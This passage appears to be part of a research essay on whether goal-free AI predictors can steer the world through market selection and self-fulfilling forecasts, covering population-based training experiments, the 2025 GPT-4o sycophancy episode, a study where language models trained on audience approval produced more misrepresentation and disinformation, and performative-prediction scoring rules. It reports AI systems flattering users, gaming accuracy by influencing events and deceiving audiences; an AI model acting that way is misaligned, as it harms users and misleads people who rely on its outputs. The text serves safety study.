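The argument that the goals are in the parts is simpler. A bank run happens only because each depositor wants their savings, even though none of them wants the bank to fail. If they stopped caring about money, the run would stop. Real markets also depend at every step on people who want something, and so does any population of predictors that customers pay for.

This shows that the goals help to cause the result, but not that they steer it. To test whether they do, we can replace each person who has a goal with a fixed rule that turns its input into an action without representing or comparing outcomes. If the process still steers to the same place, the goals were not steering it. The test can also show that a goal does steer. If you replace a hacker with a fixed list of commands, the attack fails as soon as somebody closes the hole that the list exploits.

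| Process | Who has a goal | Fixed rule in their place | Does the steering remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection under an antibiotic | Doctors and patients, who want to cure infections | A pump releases the drug every eight hours | Yes. Resistant strains spread as before |
| Market competition | Buyers and sellers, who want to gain from each trade | Programs bid at random but never at a loss | Mostly. Total gains stay near the maximum, but prices are much less stable |
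| Selection among deployed predictors | Developers and customers, who want forecasts that are useful to them | A script copies the half of the predictors whose forecasts led to the most sales, and deletes the rest | Yes, towards forecasts that raise sales, if predictors differ in this and their copies inherit the difference |
| Self-fulfilling prediction | Depositors, who want their savings | Programs withdraw the money if the announced chance of failure is above 50% | Yes. A forecast of failure still empties the bank |

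The evidence is uneven. Gode and Sunder carried out the substitution in the market row, but they replaced only the people bidding in an auction, not those who start firms, invent products or lend money. The last two rows are thought experiments. For the bank, suppose that 100 programs hold deposits and that the bank fails if more than 30 withdraw at once. If the forecast is 90%, all 100 try to withdraw, and the bank fails even if someone blocks ten of them. If the forecast is 5%, none withdraw.

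You could object that the fixed rules have goals built into them. The rule for withdrawing money copies what a worried saver would do, and Gjerstad and Shachat made the same objection about the limit on the random traders' bids. The rules did originate in people's goals, but Dennett argues in his 1990 paper that a maker's intention doesn't settle what an artefact does now. For example, an obsolete mainframe computer makes a good anchor, even though it was designed for computing.

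The rat experiments that separate goals from habits also suggest how to tell a goal from a rule that somebody with a goal left behind. In a version that Okasha describes, the experimenter makes the reward unattractive, and a rat with a goal stops working for it. If a government guarantees every deposit in the bank, savers who hear about it have no reason to queue, but the programs will go on withdrawing money whenever the forecast passes 50%. The programs can therefore empty the bank without the savers' goal, although that goal could have stopped the run.

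### Which claims survive

The claim that danger needs goals can mean that the harmful system itself must have goals, that some agent must have them, or only that some process must steer towards the harm.

Resistant bacteria refute the strictest of these claims as a general statement about harm, because neither the bacteria nor natural selection has a goal in the strict sense. A forecast that causes a bank run also refutes it, if the forecaster has no preference about the bank. Markets are a weaker counterexample because, although the market as a whole has no goal, the firms that pollute a river or overcharge their customers do. Selection among predictors would be a counterexample only if it produced harmful predictors that had not acquired goals, and the substitution in the table can't show whether it would.

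Natural selection is the only one of the four that refutes the claim that some agent must have a goal. Viruses were killing bacteria long before there were animals that could want anything. Banks, markets and deployed predictors would not exist without people who wanted things, so they don't refute the claim. The substitutions still weaken it, because they suggest that goals may be needed to set up such a process but not to keep it going.

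None of the four refutes the claim that some process must steer towards the harm, because all of them are examples of steering.

### A goal-free AI among people who want things

If an AI has no goal but the people around it do, its safety depends partly on how they use what it produces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that a system that only writes text can have a large influence if people or software act on its output, and that a system of limited ability can matter a great deal once it is widely used. Harm can occur without anyone intending it, as when a well-meaning user follows bad advice or a program carries out an unchecked instruction.

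Tests for goals would miss these problems. Arghal and colleagues warn that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as AI systems grow more capable, because a system with bad aims may have reasons to behave well, so they also look inside the network. But an inspector could look inside a goal-free predictor, correctly find no goal, and still not learn that its forecasts were about to cause a bank run. To find that risk, the inspector would have to ask who receives the forecasts and how they would respond to each possible forecast.

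It also matters whether the recipients of forecasts are people. People who want something can notice that they are not getting it and change what they do, as the savers did when the government guaranteed their deposits. If banks and investors replaced these people with software that acted on forecasts automatically, the forecasts could move at least as much money, and fewer people would be able to object. The drawback of keeping people involved is that some of them will have bad aims, and a predictor will also answer their questions.

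In the Scientist AI design, any agency the system needs is in ordinary code around the predictor, where developers can inspect it. That code may withhold a forecast, or choose the safer of two forecasts that would each come true if issued. But it doesn't control the depositors or the rules in the software they use.

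## Does keeping the best of many predictors teach them to steer?

The code around a predictor also has no control over which predictors people go on using. Suppose that several services forecast whether new shops will survive their first year, and that each sells its forecasts to its own group of lenders. An honest service says 50% for every shop, and half of its shops survive. Squared error, a standard penalty for probabilities, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result (1 for survival, 0 for closure), so the honest service scores 0.25 on every shop. A rival says 90%. Its lenders take heart and lend more, and nine in ten of their shops survive. The rival's average error is

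0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09.

If each service's share of the market grows in proportion to one minus its average error, each round multiplies the ratio of the rival's share to the honest service's by 0.91/0.75, or about 1.21. A rival that starts with 1% of the market has 46% after 23 rounds and 51% after 24. Neither service has a goal, and the rival could be a copy of the honest program with a bug that adds 40 percentage points to every answer.

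A service that forecast 10% would do equally well if its lenders panicked and nine in ten of their shops closed. A forecast of p that makes itself true has an average error of p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at either extreme. Selection for accuracy therefore favours forecasts that make the result more certain, whether the shops thrive or fail. It may soon favour forecasts of failure, because failure is often easier to guarantee than success. If lenders who refuse all credit can close 99% of shops, while the most generous lenders can save only 90%, services that forecast failure have an average error of about 0.01, compared with 0.09 for those that forecast success. Starting from equal numbers, the services that forecast failure would outnumber the others by ten to one within 28 rounds.

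All this depends on each service having its own shops. Suppose instead that every service forecasts the same shops, and that the rival's announcement raises survival to 90% for all of them. The honest service still scores 0.25 until it refits its forecasts to the new survival rate. Then it forecasts 90% too, and both services score 0.09. If refitting takes one round, the rival's share rises from 1% to 1.2% and stops there. The rival's announcement has still raised survival, but selection no longer rewards the rival for it.

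Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters who can't affect an event get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that such rules can reward manipulation when forecasts do affect events, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes scoring each predictor on how far it beats the others. It proves that predictors in a zero-sum contest for accuracy have no incentive to influence which action a decision maker takes. In toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to influence events even where the environment rewarded it. The training also removed the behavior from models that already had it, and worked faster than taking the reward away. Making a shared event easier to predict helps a predictor's competitors as much as it helps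 the predictor, so the method offers less protection when each predictor has its own customers and changes only their part of the world.

### The first experiments

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection teaches learning systems to steer. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future data. The researchers took learners that behaved as intended and added an outer loop that copied the better ones, without changing the measure of success.

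In the simplest test, a learner guesses two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But a guess above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an average total squared error of 2. A learner that always guesses zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to its error on the second but removes the error of 1 on the first, for a total of about 1.25. It does better overall by predicting the second number less accurately. The learner consists only of two adjustable numbers, its guesses, so it can't contain a model of consequences or a preference about them.

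The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both would do better if both cooperated. The learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. Always cooperating therefore earns 0 a round, and always defecting earns −½. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now and improving its own future situation, which its designers did not intend.

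The outer loop was population-based training, a method for tuning neural networks. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, it ranks them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as how fast each one learns. The copies keep what the originals learned, so the outer loop can select particular predictions directly.

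Ordinary gradient-based training passed both tests. With the outer loop, learners often failed, and more often with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying. Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects. A population of 1,000 is more likely than one of ten to include an unusual learner that does well by changing its world, and frequent copying gives that learner more chances to spread.

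The outer loop favoured this behaviour even when it ranked learners after every step by that step's score alone, because a learner's current score partly depends on its earlier moves. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next step, the original defector's earlier defection lowers its score to −½, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. The same happens to its copy one step later. Defecting therefore raises a learner's score for only one step, while learners that keep cooperating continue to earn 0.

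Q-learning, which estimates the reward that follows each action, sometimes failed even without an outer loop. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only after Krueger and colleagues gave it an artificial memory of losing by defecting and started it in the favourable state. Without that preparation, it always learned to defect. Because Q-learning mostly repeated its last move, most of the cooperation it recorded came in rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher. A correlation in a system's own records can therefore have some of the same effect as selection, at least under contrived conditions.

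### News readers who become easier to predict

Krueger and colleagues then built a crude simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each reader would click, and its prediction determined which article went at the top of the page. Readers became more interested in whatever topic they saw there. Readers who already liked that topic also became more likely to return, so the site gradually lost readers whose tastes it served badly.

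Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. The outer loop raised accuracy faster. It also changed the mix of readers and their interests faster, and changed the interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated. Better predictions caused part of this change, so they also compared equally accurate learners. The outer loop produced more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

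The threshold suggests that this kind of selection becomes a bigger problem as predictors improve, but one small simulation can't show whether it does in general. Krueger and colleagues built the shifts in readers' tastes into the environment, so the experiment is evidence only that the outer loop can make those shifts larger. The pattern also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of readers and on readers leaving faster than their interests changed.

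They proposed context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that improves its copy then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, and the outer loop ranks the newcomer higher. In the forecasting market, this would mean giving the rival's lenders to the honest service after each round. In both simple tests, context swapping reduced unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

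Swapping did not work on the news site, where the extra change was about as large with it as without it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the site had become different, so the best predictions for one set of readers were wrong for another. Swapping also made learning worse when there was no outer loop. Real groups of customers differ too, so this failure is more relevant to real markets than the success in the simple tests.

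These experiments are still unusually good evidence about goal-free predictors, because the learner in the number-guessing test is about as simple as a predictor can be. Repeated copying filled a population with predictors that made their world easier to predict, though none of them could represent that result. But the experiments did not produce a harm that requires many coordinated predictions. A single bad guess was enough to change the environment, and any learner that made it benefited almost immediately.

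### Selection inside a training run

More recent work has applied the mathematics of selection to language models, mostly within a single training run. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which Hendrycks applied to competition between AI systems, to follow traits that training never rewards directly but that tend to accompany rewarded ones. One experiment uses a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible responses to each. The reward depends only on a response's quality, and the researchers add a trait that is correlated with quality. As the equation predicts, the trait spreads if the correlation is positive and declines if it is negative.

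The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version of the replicator rule to forecast how a language model will change during reinforcement learning. It starts from the model as it was after learning from example answers. Many behaviours relevant to safety are already visible by then, but how common they are can change dramatically afterwards. If a behaviour appears in a share π of the model's answers, and those answers score better than average by an amount Ā, then each batch of training raises the behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

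constant × π × Ā.

The researchers fitted the constant to one run and used it to predict gains in reward in others. Unlike the ordinary replicator rule, the formula gives rare behaviours a slow start, which rare strains of bacteria don't have. With the same advantage, a behaviour that starts out in 1% of answers initially gains weight only a tenth as fast as one that starts out in 10%.

Both results come from training that rewards a model for what it produces, so neither concerns predictors without goals. They are still relevant to the forecasting market because they suggest that selection remains predictable in large models and that a trait can spread without anyone rewarding it. A tendency to make forecasts come true could spread this way if it happened to accompany accuracy.

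### Selection by users

Companies often choose between versions of a chatbot with an A/B test, which gives each version its own group of users, something like its own world, and compares the results. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model's replies change what users write later, so the model alters the conditions of its own evaluation. Over a long test, a version could score well because its users had adjusted to it. Reassigning users at random every day would be a form of context swapping, but it would also hide any real benefit that takes weeks to appear.

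The best-documented case of users' approval making a model more harmful began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy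 and decided to trust the users.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, people preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. After HH failed in public, OpenAI returned to a version from March called GG. GG was also sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it in use because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

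Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was public for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases. OpenAI released a safer model in August, but the pressure to please users continued. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

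This is strong evidence that selection by an audience can favour a harmful trait that the developer doesn't want. It is much weaker evidence about goal-free predictors, because GPT-4o had learned directly from users' approval. OpenAI mostly blames that training, which suggests that the model was already flattering users before the A/B test favoured it. The episode also doesn't show that the model changed what its users liked, since they may have enjoyed flattery all along.

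### Winning over a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied selection by an audience under controlled conditions. They asked two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The simplest form of training then taught the model to imitate the winning messages. A second form, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. Each task had 1,024 training items and another 1,024 for testing.

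They then had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Task and harm | Qwen's gain | Qwen's messages with the harm | Llama's gain | Llama's messages with the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
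| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 points | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 points | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 points | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 points | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One model, for example, described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Some of the paper's best-known figures make the trade-off look neater than it was, because they combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but Llama's 6.3-point gain came from the simpler training, under which misrepresentation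 rose by only 5.7%. The 14% rise came from text feedback and amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the pitches from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 comparisons. They also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. For some traits, then, the increase in harm depends on the audience.

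The models in this experiment were trying to persuade people, so they are even further from the Scientist AI than GPT-4o was. The audience also stayed the same throughout, so no model could gain by changing its future customers. The experiment compared the trained models with an untrained one, but training a model on its own messages might change it even if nobody had chosen the winners. Training a copy on randomly chosen messages would separate the effect of selection from the effect of training itself.

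### LawZero's rule about saved versions

Bengio and colleagues apply consequence invariance to checkpoints, the versions of a network that developers save during training. Under this condition, developers can compare checkpoints only on measures calculated from the fixed training data, so they can't release several and keep the one with the smallest error.

In the forecasting market, this rule would remove the rival's advantage. Suppose that developers test both services on old records in which half the shops survived. The honest service still has an error of 0.25, but the rival can't change what happened to those shops, so its error is

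0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41.

If shares grew according to this test, a rival that started with 1% of the market would have less than 0.01% after 20 rounds. The rule would also have prevented the failures in the population-based training experiments, where the outer loop ranked learners in worlds they had already affected.

Later observations can still enter the data for a new run, so it matters what the records include. If the new data show only that 90% of the shops survived, the next predictor will learn to say 90%, the same answer as the rival, even though its training run was honest. If the records also include the forecast that the lenders received, the predictor can learn that shops do better after an optimistic forecast. It can learn this fact about lenders without coming to prefer optimistic forecasts. The Scientist AI design takes the second approach by treating each released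 forecast as an action with effects. A developer who bought data from another company might not know which forecasts had influenced it.

### Who has to follow the rule

The rule applies to developers but not to their customers. Lenders who compare the two services' records will see errors of 0.25 and 0.09 and correctly conclude that the second service's forecasts are more accurate. If they all switch to it, it will take over the market even though no developer has broken the rule.

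If customers' choices did nothing more than pick a predictor, they would do limited damage. The best of N predictors is at most N times as likely to be dangerous as a single candidate, because the winner can be dangerous only if at least one of the candidates is. If each candidate has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being dangerous, choosing between 20 of them raises the chance to at most one in 50 billion. Whether the winner is dangerous would still depend mostly on the training rule.

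The limit grows quickly if developers build each new set of candidates from the last winner. After k rounds of choosing the best of N, the chance can increase by at most a factor of N^k. If a company released five versions a year and built on the most popular one, the chance could rise by at most a factor of about ten million in ten years, from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. If an automated system chose between 20 versions every day, the limit would pass a factor of a trillion within ten days and would no longer guarantee anything. The real increase could be far smaller than these limits, which also assume that nobody designs the candidates with their effects in mind.

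Each training run in such a sequence could follow the rule exactly, even if the developers chose its settings or data because the last product had sold well. To prevent this kind of selection, the rule would have to cover a product's whole history, including why the developers kept one design and dropped another. A company could do this internally by recording those reasons and limiting how often it selects designs based on their results in the world. But sales figures influence decisions in ways that are hard to record, and a company that ignored them completely would probably not last long.

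Competition is a bigger difficulty, because a company that copied whichever forecasts came true most often would gain customers from one that tested only on old records, for the same reason that the rival service did. A voluntary rule would therefore favour companies that ignored it. Regulators could require every company to follow the rule, or an independent body could score all predictors on the same new questions and publish the results. Using the same questions would remove the advantage of having separate worlds, as in the market where every service forecast the same shops. It would not help if customers cared more about sales or reassurance than accuracy, and the GPT-4o episode suggests that many do.

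### An experiment on goal-free predictors

None of this evidence covers the case that matters most for the Scientist AI, in which every predictor has followed the rule during training and selection begins only after release. An experiment could start with several hundred such predictors, trained on the same fixed records with small random differences. Each would give forecasts to its own simulated clients, whose reactions would affect later events. One selection process would copy the predictors whose forecasts came true most often, and another would copy those that clients paid for most. For comparison, researchers would also copy predictors at random, by accuracy on old records, and by accuracy in a single shared world.

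If forecasts became biased only where predictors had separate clients, and only on questions where a forecast could change the answer, selection would be the likely cause. To test whether the surviving predictors had acquired goals, researchers could then stop the copying, change the clients so that optimistic forecasts made failure more likely, and tell the predictors about the change. A predictor with a habit left over from selection would stay optimistic, like the rat that keeps running to the old spot. A predictor that had come to prefer certain results would immediately change its forecasts to bring them about.

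The experiment should also vary how many forecasting errors must occur together to cause harm. Suppose a harm requires ten particular errors, and each occurs independently in one predictor in ten. Only one predictor in ten billion would make all ten, so a population of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. If the errors bring no advantage until all ten are present, selection can't favor predictors that make only some of them. But if each error makes a predictor slightly more successful by itself, selection can accumulate them one at a time, as it did with the switches in the simplified eye.

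Flattery works in the second way, since each flattering reply can win approval separately. The guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' example of a mental-health chatbot could work the same way. If customers preferred guardrails that blocked fewer replies, each reply wrongly allowed would make the product slightly more popular, and the errors could accumulate without 10,000 independent accidents.

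## Do self-fulfilling predictions steer the world?

A forecast can make itself true even if there are no competing forecasts. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described the Last National Bank, a sound business whose customers hear a rumour that it can't repay them. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He added that the prophet would then cite the failure as proof that he had been right from the start.

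A published forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. Herbert Simon proved this in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in a separate paper that year. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some supporters stay at home when a forecast puts the candidate above 50%. The candidate then loses half a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 60% leads to a result of 55%, but a forecast of 56.7% leads to a result of 56.7%, so it is a fixed point.

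A graph with the announced share on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis shows why such a forecast exists. An accurate forecast is a point where the curve meets the diagonal. The result can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

The proof doesn't say that there is only one such point. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a bank run makes the run happen with probability

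3p² − 2p³.

Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are then all accurate. If a forecaster announces 0.4, the true probability becomes 0.352. If the forecaster announces 0.352 next, the probability becomes 0.284, and after six rounds it is below 0.01. If the first forecast is 0.6, the probability rises toward 1.

Scoring the forecasts for accuracy doesn't settle which one to announce. If r is the true probability of a run after the announcement, the expected squared error is

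(p − r)² + r(1 − r).

Here (p − r)² measures how far the forecast is from the true probability of a run, and r(1 − r) measures how unpredictable the run is. When the forecast is accurate, only the second term remains, so the score is best when the outcome is certain, as it was in the market for shop forecasts. The score is equally good whether the bank is certain to survive or certain to fail.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

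Similar feedback occurs wherever people act on predictions. A lender that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave machine learning a general framework for such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They define a model's performative risk as its average error on the data that it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

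In this formula, θ is the model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) is the pattern of events that results when people act on the model's predictions, and ℓ is the penalty on each event Z. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit D(θ) better, so retraining it on the data it produced would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

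A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference. A coin lands heads with a probability of 60%, plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If you announce 60%, the true probability becomes 62.5%. If you then announce 62.5%, it becomes 63.1%, and repeated corrections settle at the stable forecast, 63.3%. The optimal forecast is 70%. The coin then lands heads only 65% of the time, but the forecast's expected error is 0.2300, compared with 0.2322 for the stable forecast. Exaggerating makes the coin slightly more predictable, which outweighs the inaccuracy. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, an optimal model need not be the best fit to its own data.

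Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes. γ is how sharply the penalty curves around its lowest point, and β is how quickly the penalty's slope can change as the model or the data change. For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast changes the true probability by less than one point. The coin meets this condition, and each correction removes three-quarters of the remaining error. The bank doesn't meet it, because near 50% each extra point in the forecast adds about 1.5 points to the chance of a run.

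The condition also rules out jumps. Suppose an event is certain not to happen if the forecast is 50% or more, and certain to happen otherwise. Then no forecast is accurate, and a forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake will alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

Retraining towards a stable point need not involve choosing an outcome. In each round, the developers take the latest data as given and look for the model that fits them best. They never compare the worlds that different models would produce. Minimizing performative risk requires this comparison, and favours whichever world is easier to predict. A system that minimized this risk by modelling the effects of its own forecasts would have a goal in the strict sense, even if that goal were only to reduce its error.

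Retraining can still steer in the looser sense that doesn't require anyone to choose. If an outsider raises the bank forecast from 0% to 30%, later rounds of retraining bring it back to 0%. But if the outsider raises it to 60%, they take it to 100%, because the procedure doesn't favor either end.

Some researchers treat minimizing performative risk as a goal rather than a danger. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods for minimizing the risk directly. This makes sense for a lender that wants fewer losses from bad predictions, but it would be a mistake for a system that is supposed to have no influence of its own on events.

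### Scores that reward exaggeration

According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), proper scoring rules such as squared error are sure to reward honesty only if neither the forecaster nor the person asking for the forecast can influence the event, an assumption John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study what happens without this assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In their own example of a bank run, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, but none of them has the lowest expected squared error.

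| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster who starts at 20% and keeps correcting the last error will settle at 10%, and the bank will probably survive. If the forecaster wants the best score instead, they will announce that a run is certain, whatever their earlier forecast was. Predicting a certain run is inaccurate and nearly always ruins the bank, but it scores better than any accurate forecast.

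A slight exaggeration can improve a forecast's score. If the forecast for the coin rises one point from its stable value of 63.3%, the penalty for inaccuracy grows by less than 0.0001, because it depends on the square of a small number. The coin also becomes slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected error by about 0.0007. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule favors an inaccurate forecast in some situations, including some with only one accurate forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at an extreme. In their simulations with a standard scoring rule, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

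They also prove a limit on the error. The best-scoring forecast can differ from the truth by at most

(influence of the forecast) × (steepness of the scoring curve) / (curvature of the scoring curve).

The scoring curve gives the expected score of an accurate forecast at each probability. For yes-or-no questions, designers can choose a curve that makes this limit as small as they like if they know the forecast's influence is bounded. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no scoring rule can do this for questions with more than two possible answers.

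A scoring rule can favour one outcome even if it makes the forecaster almost perfectly accurate. The scoring curve for a strictly proper rule always bends upwards, so its highest point is at one end or both. In the bank example, where forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would all be accurate, every such rule gives its top score when a run is either certain to happen or certain not to. If the curve is higher at 1 than at 0, the forecaster does best by forecasting 1 and so causing a run. Someone who chose the rule with only accuracy in mind may therefore have determined whether the bank suffers a run.

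Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training methods that don't reward forecasters for their influence. Repeated retraining, some methods that learn from a sequence of results, and prediction markets all lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts. None of them guarantees that the accurate forecast will be good for the people it affects.

### Prognoses that hide their own mistakes

Some of the best evidence of harm comes from intensive care. When a patient remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors use brain scans, reflexes and other signs to estimate the chance of recovery. If it looks very poor, they and the family often decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* explains that nobody can learn from a mistaken prognosis in such a case, because the death looks like the outcome the doctors predicted. The death then enters the records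 that other doctors use to decide which signs are reliable.

These records don't show whether the patients who died could have recovered. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this for 1,431 deaths at one American centre. About 60% of the deaths followed the withdrawal of life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the rest resulted from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four specialists studied each case, and each estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. At least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more for 64% of the patients, and every specialist did so for 16%.

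The typical estimate was still below 1%, so most of these patients would probably have died anyway. If we take the most pessimistic specialist's estimate in every case, and the lowest figure consistent with the published bands, about six of the 1,431 would have recovered. The real number could be much larger, but it could also be smaller, since the specialists were estimating something nobody observed.

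In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients in German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest, and whose doctors did not withdraw life support during the first four weeks. A third had a good outcome a year later. Doctors had tested the eye reflexes of 29 of the patients with good outcomes in the first week, and five had shown no response, which guidelines treat as a bad sign. If doctors had withdrawn life support from these five because of that sign, it would have seemed right every time.

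But no patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome. Goetze and colleagues had excluded patients whose doctors withdrew life support early, and they found that these patients' signs were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly. These findings suggest that careful doctors can avoid many mistaken prognoses by waiting and combining several tests. They don't rule out the harm that Elmer and colleagues describe, particularly where doctors decide sooner or rely on a single sign.

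van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) extend the concern to computer models in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Suppose a model correctly reports that 30% of one group of cancer patients survive with treatment, compared with 80% of another group. If doctors decide that treating the first group is futile, its survival rate may fall to 5%. The model will then separate the groups even better than before. As King and Mertens (2023) observe, it is hard to find fault with a streak of true predictions. Neither the model nor the reflex test has a preference about the patients, and the doctors want them to recover, but the prediction can still help to kill them.

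### Does anything search for the prophecy?

A doctor or a retrained model may arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction without looking for one. Researchers disagree about whether a more capable predictor would look for such predictions. In October 2019, Abram Demski published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story about a start-up whose machine answers questions about the future and learns by reducing its prediction error. The start-up's staff argue about whether such a machine might manipulate its customers. One engineer says the machine does not separate its answer from the event it expects, so the probability of the event given the answer is one.

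John Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that ordinary machine learning has no such self-awareness. A program that learns from data about itself treats that data like any other. It may have a model of "the Predict-O-Matic" without connecting this model to the calculation it is running. If it tried to simulate its own next answer in full, the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end. Maxwell compares the program with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, realizes that saying so will make investors sell, and looks for something to write that will still be true after people have read it. This takes an extra step, which Maxwell sees no reason for a predictor to take by default.

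The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger disagreed with Maxwell about the self-awareness. A predictor trained on data about itself might have to represent how it makes predictions twice, once in the machinery that makes them and once in its model of the world. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, so he expects the network to use the same machinery for both. Maxwell answered that a program doesn't automatically recognize its own workings, just as having a brain doesn't make someone a neuroscientist.

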